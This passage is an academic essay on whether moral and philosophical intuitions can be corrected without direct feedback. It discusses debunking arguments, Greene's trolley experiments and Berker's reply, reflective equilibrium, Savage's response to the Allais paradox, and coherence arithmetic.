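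*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result for forecasting over a longer period, four years of tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Each year, volunteers chose from 100 or more questions and estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a training module of less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often events of that type happen. They scored each forecast by the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what occurred, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a probability of 80 percent scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it does not. The trained group did between 6 and 11 percent better than the others.

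That gain is small for an individual forecast but remarkable for an hour's work, in a field where Tetlock had found experts no better than newspaper readers. It suggests that people can correct a bias they know about if they also learn what to do instead. The videos are the most encouraging part for philosophers, because the people who watched them improved without any feedback on their own answers.

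But the researchers had feedback even when the viewers did not. They could choose what to put in the video and check whether it worked because logic and statistics determine the right answers to their problems, and events show whether a forecast was right. Someone making a video on moral judgment would not know which remedies to recommend. Telling people to correct for a bias can also make their judgments worse, because they may overcorrect if they do not know how large it is. A philosopher who reads that people judge a friend's lie more leniently when cases come in one order than in another still does not know which order gives the right answer, or whether either does.

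Moral judgments can be scored for consistency without knowing which ones are true. A training game could present the same case in two wordings, some weeks apart, and tell players whenever they had contradicted themselves. Players would probably learn to contradict themselves less. Whether they became more accurate would depend on how they resolved the conflicts. Assuming that there are correct answers, a player who settles each contradiction by tossing a coin and sticks to the result will get about half of these cases right, the same as when she contradicted herself. She would do better to treat them as undecided until she has some reason to think that one of the wordings misled her.

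## Does knowing how an intuition is produced help to correct it?

Psychology might help philosophers correct an intuition by identifying which feature of a case sets it off, so that they can ask whether that feature matters. Weinberg found this theoretical illumination missing for philosophical intuitions, but we have it for some illusions. A stick half under water looks bent because light changes direction at the surface, and anyone who knows this knows which impression to discount and roughly by how much.

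*Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From* (De Cruz 2014) suggests that psychology can do something similar for philosophy. De Cruz traces many intuitions about cases to abilities that nearly all children develop early, such as telling what other people believe and want. Knowing where an intuition comes from would then give philosophers the independent check that Cummins thought they lacked. Take the verdict that Smith did not know that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. De Cruz would first find out whether people are usually right in daily life about who knows what. She would then ask whether the same ability is reliable for Gettier's stories, which strain a reader's working memory because several events come together unexpectedly.

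Her clearest example comes from the philosophy of religion. Design arguments treat the order and apparent purposes in nature as evidence that somebody designed it, and they rely on an intuition that natural things exist for a purpose. Children have this intuition by the age of four or five. They prefer the explanation that mountains are there for climbing to the explanation that a lot of stuff piled up, and they suggest that lions exist "to go in the zoo". Most adults know that such explanations are wrong, but they are more likely to accept that the sun radiates heat to nurture life on earth when they have to answer quickly. People with Alzheimer's disease, who have probably forgotten the explanations they learned at school, go back to explaining nature as children do.

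De Cruz concludes that this gives some cause for concern about design arguments. She adds that the researchers measured the tendency by counting wrong answers, so they could not show that every intuition of purpose is mistaken. Still, physics explains why the sun shines without appealing to a purpose. If people sense a purpose even in cases like this, their sense of purpose elsewhere is weaker evidence that a purpose exists. Moral philosophers can't check intuitions against physics, so they usually try to discredit an intuition by finding something that influences it and that everybody agrees is irrelevant.

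### The steps of a debunking argument

A debunking argument explains why people have an intuition in a way that leaves less reason to believe it. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The intuition depends on some factor F.
2. F is irrelevant to whether the intuition is correct.
3. So the intuition carries little weight.

Joshua Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, illustrates the pattern with juries in death penalty cases. Researchers have found that the defendant's race affects these juries' decisions. To conclude that the juries are unfair, we also need the moral premise that race ought to make no difference. That premise would not be enough without the finding, because a juror can be influenced by race and sincerely deny it.

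An intuition is not evidence if people would have been just as likely to have it whether or not it was true. Discovering this about the intuition that an act is wrong removes one reason to think the act is wrong, but gives no reason to think it is permissible. Similarly, a man convicted by a biased jury may still be guilty, and someone would have to look at the rest of the evidence to find out.

### Pushing and dropping

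Most people approve of turning the runaway trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five, and disapprove of pushing the man off the footbridge. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tried to find out what it is about the footbridge case that people object to. They approached people in public places in New York and Boston and paid each of them three dollars to read a single version of the story. In every version a bystander called Joe can save five workmen by making another workman, who is wearing a heavy backpack, fall in front of the trolley. Only the method changes:

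| What Joe does | Readers | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the man with his hands | 154 | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor, using a switch beside the man | 160 | 59% |
| Opens the trapdoor from a distance | 82 | 63% |

Using a pole removes physical contact, and moving the switch further away removes closeness, but neither change made a significant difference. The significant difference was between the pole and the nearby switch. Greene and colleagues call the feature that distinguishes these two cases personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that acts directly on the victim. In the switch case, Joe's finger opens the trapdoor, but gravity moves the man into the trolley's path.

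Readers may not have believed that a falling man would stop a trolley, so the researchers asked them afterwards how likely the plan was to work in real life and adjusted for their answers. These expectations had some effect, but adjusting for them reduced the difference between the ordinary switch case and the footbridge case by only about 10 percent. A second set of stories gave a similar result. Five swimmers will drown unless somebody lightens a speedboat by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible, people gave an average of 2.28 to pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 to pushing him out with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he tumbled off the back.

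Personal force does not always matter. In another experiment, Joe has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch. If he collides with a man on the way and knocks him off, readers judge this about as acceptable as killing someone by diverting the trolley. If he has to push the man aside, they judge it significantly worse. So people seem to react to force only when the agent uses it on purpose to get what he wants.

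Out of every hundred readers, about 69 rejected pushing in the footbridge case and 41 rejected using the nearby trapdoor. If everyone who objected to the trapdoor also objected to the push, 28 of the 69 objected to the push only because Joe used his muscles. The argument about personal force gives the other 41 no reason to change their minds, because they would have objected anyway.

### What Singer and Greene concluded

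Peter Singer, a leading utilitarian, had already argued in 2005 that we should ignore our reaction to the footbridge, and that philosophers are mistaken to build theories by fitting them to intuitions of this sort. He relied on earlier experiments in which Greene scanned people's brains while they thought about such cases, and which suggested that the footbridge provokes a stronger emotional reaction. Singer argued that for most of human history people lived in small groups and could kill only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved an immediate reaction against that kind of violence. He thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing became possible a million years ago or only two hundred years ago.

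Greene's argument in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014, reprinted 2015) is more careful. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick emotional reactions, and a manual mode, which is conscious reasoning. He thinks the judgments typical of deontology, the family of theories on which rights and duties limit what we may do for the greater good, come mainly from the automatic settings, while judgments that weigh costs against benefits come mainly from conscious reasoning.

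Greene's other main premise, as Lott (2016) explains in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, is that automatic reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them, whether through our own lives, our culture or our genes. It would be a "cognitive miracle" if they also worked well on problems we have too little experience with. Greene argues that we should rely more on reasoning for unfamiliar problems, and he counts the footbridge case as one. He concludes that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

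Like Kahneman and Klein on nurses and stockbrokers, Greene makes trust in a quick judgment depend on whether the judge has had a chance to learn. But it is hard to decide which problems are unfamiliar. Greene suggests two signs of an unfamiliar problem, that it comes from recent cultural change or that people disagree about it even though they seem to agree on the facts. By the second sign, nearly every dispute in moral philosophy is unfamiliar, including the one about consequentialism. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises the whole notion of unfamiliarity. The notion is also hard to apply to the footbridge case, because nobody has experience of stopping trolleys with people, but human beings have a great deal of experience of people who push others to their deaths.

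Reasoning also needs starting premises. Greene points out that everyone, whatever their theory, agrees that producing better results is better if all else is equal. But the dispute is about whether anything besides results matters, and counting deaths can't settle that.

### Berker's objection

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) replies to Singer and to Greene's earlier work. Berker first rejects some arguments for dismissing intuitions. An intuition that comes from emotion is not thereby unreliable, because emotions may be one way of noticing what matters. Calling an intuition a faulty mental shortcut requires knowing the right answer, as psychologists did with puzzles like the bat and ball. Nor does an intuition's evolutionary origin discredit it, since our capacity to reason about costs and benefits evolved too.

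That leaves the argument from irrelevant factors, which Berker considers the best of them. He objects that its second step, the claim that F is irrelevant, is itself a moral intuition and not a finding from brain scans. Once we have that intuition, the scans add nothing, because the argument would be just as good if the reaction had nothing to do with emotion.

Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science useless, and the jury example supports him. He adds that his premise does not favour his own side, because hardly anyone, whatever their moral theory, thinks that it matters in itself whether Joe uses his muscles. Likewise, participants in an earlier experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues often dismissed force as irrelevant when they noticed that it had influenced their answers.

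Both seem to be right about different things. The argument depends little on brain scans, and Greene himself says they are not essential to it. The trapdoor experiment contributes more. A philosopher thinking alone might have suspected that pushing makes a difference, but she could hardly have known that people judge pushing someone with a pole to be as bad as pushing him by hand, and dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch to be much less bad.

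Berker's stronger objection is that people may not be responding to muscular force. He asks what they would say if Joe forced the man off the bridge at knifepoint, threatened his family, or tricked him into stepping backwards. The experimenters did not test these cases. If people found them just as bad as pushing, they might be responding to something like coercion or betrayal, which plausibly does matter. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, concedes that the theory is incomplete. People also recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, for instance, even though pulling a trigger is more like flipping a switch than like pushing.

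If muscular force is irrelevant, the push and the trapdoor deserve the same verdict, but it is still unclear which verdict to correct. Pushing could be better than it seems, or the trapdoor could be worse. Suppose a house has smoke alarms only in the kitchen. Whether an alarm goes off depends partly on which room is burning, which is irrelevant to whether there is a fire, but the kitchen alarm is still good evidence of one. Similarly, people's horror at the push might be good evidence that it is wrong, and using the trapdoor might be just as wrong even though it horrifies them less.

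Greene answers that the number of deaths is the same in all four versions, so counting them cannot explain why people's verdicts differ, and the emotional reaction must be responsible. This identifies the source of the inconsistency, but a reaction that is sometimes missing when it should occur may still be right when it does occur. Greene grants that deontological thinking might be generally right and that our intuitions might only apply it badly. To go further, he has to rely on the claim that our reactions to unfamiliar problems are untrustworthy.

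Lott thinks science is unnecessary even in the example Greene uses to argue that it can challenge our values. In the example, a half-brother and half-sister who first met as adults fall in love, and both have had operations that make pregnancy very unlikely. Greene argues that our disgust evolved to prevent genetic disease, which is hardly a danger here, and that if we have no other reason to condemn the couple, we should not. Lott replies that if we have a good reason to condemn them, it does not matter where the disgust came from, and if we have none, we should probably stop condemning them whatever its origin.

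Lott's reply works only if the disgust never counts as a reason. In the method of cases it does count, or at least an intuition of wrongness does, which is why the surgeon case is a problem for act utilitarianism. A philosopher who gives an intuition some weight before finding an argument for it has to reconsider when she learns that it protects against a danger that is absent from the case. Debunking arguments therefore matter more the more a philosopher relies on intuitions.

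### How far the doubt spreads

Singer's story about our ancestors works differently from the trapdoor experiment, and it is harder to limit to particular intuitions. In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane argued that such evolutionary debunking arguments are likely to apply to all our moral judgments. The arguments assume that natural selection favoured intuitions that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not those intuitions were true. But selection presumably shaped the conviction that pain is bad at least as much as the horror of pushing people. A utilitarian who dismisses the horror because of its origin may also have to dismiss the conviction, which utilitarianism needs.

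Singer hoped to avoid this by separating judgments that we owe to evolution and culture from those that have a rational basis. Berker calls that a false choice, since a judgment can belong to both groups. Other philosophers have accepted the wider conclusion. Richard Joyce holds that none of our moral judgments are justified. Sharon Street argues that none of our value judgments would be justified if values existed independently of us. She takes this as a reason to think that they do not.

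Kahane also pointed out that such arguments assume there are moral truths that our intuitions could get wrong. If someone's horror at the footbridge case expresses what she cares about rather than describing anything, the fact that it evolved does not make it mistaken. She may still decide not to be guided by it once she learns what triggers it.

The argument about pushing does not extend to other intuitions in the same way. To apply it to another intuition, someone has to find a factor that influences that intuition but that nearly everyone considers irrelevant. This is slow and leaves most intuitions unchallenged, but it can give a philosopher good reason to trust one intuition less without undermining the premises she needs to reach that conclusion.

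### Origins as a reason for trust

Knowing where an intuition comes from can also make it more credible. Jennifer Nagel argues that our intuitions about knowledge are generally reliable because, as social creatures, we need to judge correctly what others know. De Cruz is not fully convinced, because useful judgments can be systematically wrong when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. A child surrounded by helpful adults may do best to credit them with knowledge too readily, while someone surrounded by liars may do best to be too reluctant to credit them with it.

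Peter Railton argued more broadly in 2014 that intuitions, including moral ones, come from sophisticated systems that keep learning from experience, rather than from crude alarms. His example is a lawyer who has a correct gut feeling that a trial is going badly for her client, although everything looks fine on the surface. Years of practice have taught her to respond to the jurors' faces and posture, even if she cannot say what she has noticed. The nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies were in much the same position.

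But the lawyer's feeling is a prediction, and she hears the verdict at the end of each trial. Because she gets this direct feedback, Railton's example is less helpful to moral philosophers than it looks. To apply it to ethics, we need to know what people learn their moral intuitions from.

One theory, which Greene finds the most promising, comes from Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett. They suggest that people attach a good or bad feeling to a type of action according to what has followed from it in the past. The mind stores a value for the action and adjusts it after each experience:

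new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose pushing people starts with a value of 0, each push has a result of −10 because somebody gets hurt, and the learning rate is one half. The value falls to −5 after one experience, −7.5 after two, and −8.75 after three. The mind stores this number but not the reasons for it. When a philosopher then stipulates that a particular push will save five people, the stored value is still −8.75, so pushing still feels terrible. A separate system that works out the results from the description may evaluate the push favorably.

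If this theory is right, our aversion to pushing people is well founded in ordinary life, because it rests on a record of people getting hurt. It is much less informative about the footbridge case, where the usual results do not follow. Some of this learning involves direct feedback. A child who shoves another child sees him cry and learns that shoving hurts. But she learns that hurting him was wrong largely from what adults say.

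### Learning rules from a few examples

Shaun Nichols and four colleagues studied this second kind of learning in 2016. Many people judge it worse to do harm than to allow it, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether they are right. Nichols and his colleagues suggested that people learn this distinction by drawing sensible inferences from the examples they encounter.

The idea comes from research on how people learn words. If somebody shows you three Dalmatians and calls each of them a "fep", you will probably conclude that the word means Dalmatian. If it meant dog, it would be an odd coincidence that all three were Dalmatians. The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a child sees people get into trouble three times, each time for putting a toy on a shelf. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, which covers, say, ten possible offences. Or it might also forbid leaving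 toys that are already there, which adds ten more. If the examples are a random sample of offences, each case of putting a toy there has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. The three examples therefore multiply the odds in favour of the narrow rule by eight. A child who first thought the two rules equally likely should now be 89 percent sure of the narrow one.

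Nichols and his colleagues found that adults who read about just one offence, in which somebody deliberately brought about an outcome, tended to conclude that the rule forbade producing the outcome but not allowing it. One example should only double the odds that the rule is this narrow, so the participants apparently already expected rules to work that way.

In 2017, Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested whether such an expectation could be learned. They taught each participant three rules. For some people, all three forbade only producing an outcome, and for others they also forbade allowing it. Everyone then learned a new rule from examples and judged what it covered. People whose earlier rules had forbidden allowing an outcome were more likely to think the new rule did too. In a second experiment, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. People's expectation about a new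 rule can therefore come from the rules they already know.

This is some defence of the intuition that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who has the intuition may have reasoned well from the evidence around her, rather than simply reacting emotionally. But she has reasoned about what the rules are, not whether they are good. An eighteenth-century officer who saw what happened to men who declined a duel could infer from two or three examples that a gentleman must accept a challenge. He would have been right about the code, but more examples of its enforcement could not have shown him that it was bad.

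Better learning can even make intuitions less accurate. Suppose that a community's rules give the right answer to 80 percent of yes-or-no moral questions, and that a learner reproduces the community's answers with 95 percent accuracy. She will be right about 77 percent of the time. If the community is right about only 30 percent of the questions, she will be right about 32 percent of the time, and would do better by tossing a coin. This is another case of what Hogarth calls a wicked environment, because the people who correct her will tell her that she is doing well.

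So one can accept everything that Railton and Nichols say about learning and still think that philosophers who appeal to a moral intuition must explain why it deserves trust. Rats can draw statistical inferences too, presumably because this helps them find food and avoid danger. A good learning system may not have had the chance to learn about a given subject. Intuitions about whether an act will hurt, frighten or humiliate someone come from a good learning system that has had this chance, because people can find out when these intuitions are mistaken. An intuition that the act is wrong may include a good deal of this knowledge, and deserves more trust to the extent that it does.

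### Whether the intuition itself changes

Railton's lawyer improved through practice, and De Cruz thinks philosophers have some practised intuitions as well. A Hume scholar can sense how Hume would have answered an objection he never met. She can check this sense against his writings, which makes her more accurate about his views but not about whether he was right. De Cruz thinks verdicts on imaginary cases come largely from early-developing abilities philosophers share with everyone else. Philosophers' practice is in inventing cases that bring out those verdicts.

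The Persian philosopher Avicenna, who died in 1037, asked readers to imagine a man created in mid-air, with no sensation of anything, including his own body. Avicenna thought that the man would still be aware of himself, and concluded that the self is not physical. De Cruz traces the intuition to a general human habit, found by psychologists, of thinking about minds and bodies separately, as when we say that a dead grandfather would never have agreed to something. A philosopher who learns this has some reason to be wary of the argument, but she will probably still find it easy to imagine the man.

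Other intuitions seem equally hard to correct. Ivy League physical scientists know why moss grows on rocks, but under time pressure they were more likely to accept that it forms there to stop soil erosion. Both they and people with doctorates in the humanities accepted such explanations less often than the public did, which suggests that the scientists' resistance came from something more general than knowledge of physics. They may have been quicker to overrule what first came to mind.

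People can learn to distrust their intuitions from mistakes in an unrelated field. Greene describes an experiment in which he and Joe Paxton gave people arithmetic puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem before asking them about moral dilemmas. Their answers to the dilemmas were more consequentialist, apparently because the puzzles had made them suspicious of their first reactions. Any philosopher can get direct feedback in arithmetic, but it can only teach her to hesitate. Whether the more consequentialist answers in the experiment were better depends on whether consequentialism is right about those cases.

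On the learning theory that Greene favours, a feeling should change only when new experience changes the stored value, and reading about the feeling's origin provides no such experience. A surgeon's first incision probably feels worse than her hundredth because by then she has watched patients recover. John Newton presumably got used to his work on slave ships without learning anything that justified it. A philosopher who teaches the footbridge case for twenty years may lose her horror at it without ever seeing anyone saved by a push, and she cannot tell from the change in feeling whether her judgment has improved.

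## Can fit with other beliefs serve as feedback?

A philosopher without direct feedback can still ask whether her judgment fits her other beliefs. If it conflicts with a principle she accepts, at least one is mistaken, and she can discover this by reflection alone. Much of moral philosophy works this way, and Rini relied on this method when she replied to Ryberg that philosophers check intuitions against one another.

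Philosophers call the procedure reflective equilibrium, a name that John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with her considered judgments, those she made in circumstances suited to moral thinking. She then looks for principles that agree with those judgments, explain them and extend to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or the other until everything fits. In the usual "wide" version, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

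Each conflict between beliefs is feedback that counts against both. Suppose a student is 80 percent confident of act utilitarianism and 90 percent confident that the surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, and then realises that these cannot both be true. If the two opinions were independent, she had been giving an 8 percent chance to the principle being true and the verdict false, 18 percent to the reverse, and 2 percent to both being false. Only these possibilities remain, so her confidence should drop to about 29 percent in the principle (8 out of 28) and about 64 percent in the verdict (18 out of 28).

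Her tutor is also 90 percent confident in the verdict, but is 95 percent confident in utilitarianism. The same calculation lowers the tutor's confidence to 66 percent in utilitarianism and 31 percent in the verdict. Both noticed the conflict and responded sensibly, but the student now doubts utilitarianism and the tutor doubts the intuition.

So the outcome depends on how strongly each person was committed beforehand. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends this and argues that people should include even weak convictions in the process, because many weak ones may together outweigh a strong one. That is good advice if people tend to be more confident where they are more accurate. Kahneman and Klein gave reasons to doubt this, at least where nobody has corrected them.

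### Savage's lunch

The best-known case of someone revising an intuition to fit a principle comes from the theory of rational choice. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe how the American statistician Leonard Savage presented his theory at a conference in Paris in May 1952. During a lunch break the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices. In the dollar amounts that Savage later used, they were these:

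- Situation 1: Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.
- Situation 2: Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. It seems foolish to risk a guaranteed fortune for a larger one, but if you will probably get nothing anyway, a 10 percent chance of the larger prize looks better than an 11 percent chance of the smaller one.

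Savage's own theory rules out this pair of choices. It implies that a rational person acts as if she gave each outcome a value, u, and chose the gamble with the highest average value. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0).

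Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 gives exactly the opposite inequality, whatever values one puts in.

This part of the theory rests on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. So he should buy now, without waiting for the result. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

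To see how the principle applied to his own choices, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In both situations, the choice matters only if one of the first eleven of the 100 tickets comes up, and in that case the two situations are identical. Savage asked himself whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, found that he would not, and concluded that he should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt an "intuitive attraction" to his first answer.

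### Where was the error?

Allais thought that Savage should have given up his axioms instead of changing his preference. According to a popular retelling, The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010), he announced that Savage must either abandon the axioms or admit to being irrational. He thought a prudent person may reasonably set a special value on certainty. If so, tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because in Situation 1 they are part of what makes the half million certain. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has missed out on a fortune she could simply have accepted, whereas someone who takes Gamble 4 and draws the same ticket has lost something she never expected to have.

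Savage could also have satisfied the sure-thing principle by switching to Gamble 2, since the principle forbids only the combination of Gambles 1 and 4. He kept Gamble 1 because, looking at the table, he found he would rather have the gift. Dietrich and colleagues point out that this preference was another immediate reaction, which he had because the table presented the problem differently. He had used one intuition to overrule another. They suggest he trusted the second intuition because the table suits his theory, which describes every choice in terms of what happens in each possible state of the world.

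Savage's table does not necessarily persuade other people. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put Allais's questions to 29 people, and 59 percent of them made the choices that Savage had made at lunch. Slovic and Tversky then gave these people the sure-thing argument, attributed to a "Dr S", and gave the rest an argument for Allais's side, attributed to a "Dr A". Most people in both groups stuck to their answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive. The sample was much too small to show how people in general respond. Still, nobody who sees the sum worked out goes on defending the answer of ten cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle. That answer conflicts with arithmetic, which is not in doubt, so it clearly has to be given up.

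Moral philosophers are usually in Savage's position. In the introduction to his dissertation, *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas* (2012), David Killoren sets out the trolley problem as four claims that cannot all be true, in a version where the trolley threatens twenty people:

1. One must divert the trolley onto the side track, where it will kill one person.
2. One must not push a man off a bridge to stop it.
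3. The first two claims are both true only if there is a morally relevant difference between the cases.
4. There is no morally relevant difference between the cases.

Any three of these claims make a valid argument against the remaining one. Some philosophers reject the first claim, and many consequentialists reject the second. Those who think it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect reject the fourth. Killoren suggests rejecting the third, so that the agent in each case has an absolute duty to kill the one and an absolute duty not to, and will do wrong whatever happens. After some forty years of work on the problem, philosophers knew that at least one of the claims was false but still disagreed about which.

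### Simplicity and explanation

The quality of the resulting theory might show which belief to give up, even if the conflict itself cannot. Bach's *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* proposes that a theory's simplicity, explanatory power and ability to unify different subjects are signs that it is accurate. A philosopher who can recognise these signs would meet the success-identification requirement, because she could tell success from failure.

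His example is Ruth Millikan's theory of functions. Very roughly, the function of a thing is whatever its ancestors did that helps to explain why there are more things of that kind. The theory covers livers, which clean the blood, and the tail slaps beavers use to warn of danger. It also covers headlights and, more controversially, beliefs, and it gives a simple account of false beliefs as malfunctions. Aristotle's category of everything beyond the moon's orbit, by contrast, explained nothing, and Bach takes that as a sign that it did not pick out a real kind.

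The most original part of the proposal is its account of how anyone learns to recognise the signs. People make theories all the time, about how the mice are getting into the basement or how local politics will go, and they often find out whether they were right. Over the years, Bach thinks, they pick up a feeling for what successful theories have in common, even if they cannot put it into words. Once philosophers have studied a subject well enough to know what needs explaining, they apply this skill to theories that nobody can check in the same way. Some never acquire the feeling, and others train in a misguided school, which would explain why only some philosophers become good judges of theories.

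This is an ingenious answer to the developmental challenge. On Bach's account, moral philosophers can get direct feedback from the mice, so they don't need the experience of correct moral answers that critics such as Ryberg and Clarke assumed was necessary.

But Bach assumes without argument that these virtues indicate truth, and says he would need a different case if they did not. He mentions James Ladyman and Juha Saatsi among the philosophers who doubt it and think the value of such virtues may be merely practical. A simple theory is easier to teach, remember and apply whether or not it is true. Simplicity can count as feedback only if true theories about the subject are simple more often than false ones, and success with mice shows this only about things like mice. Bach replies that philosophical theories, like scientific ones, describe clusters of properties that hold together in the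 world, so a theory that has found such a cluster will explain a lot. He admits there may be no such clusters for philosophers to find.

Act utilitarianism is one of the simplest moral theories, and it applies one principle to everything from medicine to taxation. If simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics, philosophers have some feedback against the intuition that a surgeon shouldn't kill one patient to save five others, and against most of the other intuitions that have led them to reject utilitarianism. If it isn't, a list of half a dozen separate duties may be nearer the truth. Explanatory power doesn't settle the matter either, because utilitarians and their critics disagree about which verdicts a theory should explain and which it should explain away.

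### Learning from colleagues, or conforming to them

Philosophers also challenge one another's intuitions directly. In *Forming Impressions*, a Brains Blog post about his 2020 book of the same name, Elijah Chudnoff argues that such reasoning can improve intuitions, not only keep or discard them. Philosophers draw distinctions, clarify meanings and propose analogies, and afterwards different things seem true. On his view, much of philosophy consists of philosophers talking one another into what they consider better intuitions, and nobody has to be a recognised expert for this to work.

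Kripke tells his story about Gödel and Schmidt in the second lecture of *Naming and Necessity*. Someone who has read the first lecture has learnt distinctions that help her see what to say about it, while people who answer a survey have not. So Chudnoff thinks this reader need not give up her verdict even if she learns that irrelevant factors influence answers to such surveys, because she knows that other influences also affect her.

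A reader of the post objected that these influences help only if they bring people closer to the truth. Without a check on the intuitions before or afterwards, he wrote, philosophers may just be rearranging bad data. Chudnoff replied that it would be too strict to require philosophers to prove, without relying on any intuitions, that each verdict had improved. If they only need to know that drawing distinctions often helps, he thinks they easily meet that requirement.

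Kripke's first lecture may improve readers' intuitions by drawing distinctions, but it also prepares them to accept his view. An equally gifted defender of description theories might have prepared them to accept the opposite view. Here there is evidence that Kripke led them the right way, since Devitt and Porot found that ordinary speakers use names much as he said. But when an ethics lecturer persuades her class to accept her verdict on the footbridge case, evidence about usage can't show whether the students have learnt something or given in.

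It matters whether students are learning something or only absorbing the lecturer's opinions, because both can feel like insight. A student who sees for the first time that every whole number pairs off with its double has learnt something about infinity, and would have seen the same thing whoever showed her the pairing. Another student says that he would push the man off the footbridge, hears people laugh, and by the end of term finds pushing unthinkable. If he can apply the lecturer's distinction to cases that the class never discussed, he has at least grasped it, but Bach's quack doctor can also teach pupils to apply the rules of snake-oil medicine to new patients. It is a better sign if the distinction sometimes leads students to conclusions that the lecturer dislikes, because a class that only repeated her opinions could not reach them.

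Philosophers may also agree because students who find the standard verdicts baffling drop the subject. Those students would then be missing from the profession, much as the candidates who failed the test were missing from what Hogarth's personnel manager saw. The people who remain would agree more than the people who started, even if nobody had changed her mind. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* raises the related worry that philosophers' principles taint their judgments about cases, and recommends using public opinion as a source of considered judgments instead.

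### Eleven judgments

Beliefs can also fit together perfectly and all be wrong. Imagine a philosopher to whom pain seems bad only when a right-handed person suffers it. One simple principle, that only right-handed people's pain matters, explains all her judgments about cases, and nothing in her beliefs about pain would prompt her to revise them. If she also thinks that skin colour makes no difference to how much someone's pain matters, a critic can ask why handedness should. Considering rival principles helps by raising questions like this. But she might answer that handedness just seems different, and go on judging as before.

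Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made this objection in their 2010 paper "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?". They argued that a person could follow the method perfectly and still end up with unreasonable beliefs because she started with unreasonable ones.

Making judgments fit together can improve them or make them worse, depending on how accurate they were at the start. Suppose a philosopher judges eleven cases, and a correct principle implies that they all deserve the same verdict, but not which one. Her judgments are independent of one another, and each is 60 percent likely to be right. If she makes them fit by adopting her more common verdict for all eleven, she will be right about 75 percent of the time, without anyone having told her an answer. But if each judgment is only 45 percent likely to be right, making them fit lowers her accuracy to about 37 percent.

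The same figures hold for eleven colleagues who judge one case and go with the majority. The mathematics, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, shows when agreement among colleagues is a useful signal. Their independence matters as much as their accuracy, because if six of the eleven repeat their old supervisor's verdict, the majority is right only as often as the supervisor.

One person's judgments can fail to be independent because a single bias affects many of them. Suppose the philosopher is right 70 percent of the time on three topics out of four, but only 30 percent of the time on the fourth, where she has a prejudice. Her average is still 60 percent. Making eleven judgments fit raises her accuracy to about 92 percent on the first three topics and lowers it to about 8 percent on the fourth. Her overall accuracy rises to about 71 percent, but she has become worse on the topic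 where she was already worst, and her judgments there now look as coherent as the rest.

Defenders of the method generally accept that the starting judgments need some merit of their own. Baumberger and Brun, for example, require that enough of a person's commitments be credible independently of how well they cohere. This deals with the right-handed philosopher if something discredits her intuitions, but it leaves open where that credibility comes from. As *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) notes, critics have long claimed that the method leads to relativism unless it is really intuitionism, the view that we simply have to trust some moral intuitions. *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) argues that the method cannot explain how moral knowledge is possible, because its real task is to describe our moral sensibilities.

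### Better than a coin?

Philosophers need some reason to think that moral intuitions are right more often than not. Killoren defends this minimal claim in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement* (2010). In his example, Jeb and Matt both want to do the right thing. Jeb considers the facts and does what seems right to him, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren asks whether there is any good reason to think that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's. He assumes that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anybody intuits, and that intuitions are our only source of information about them.

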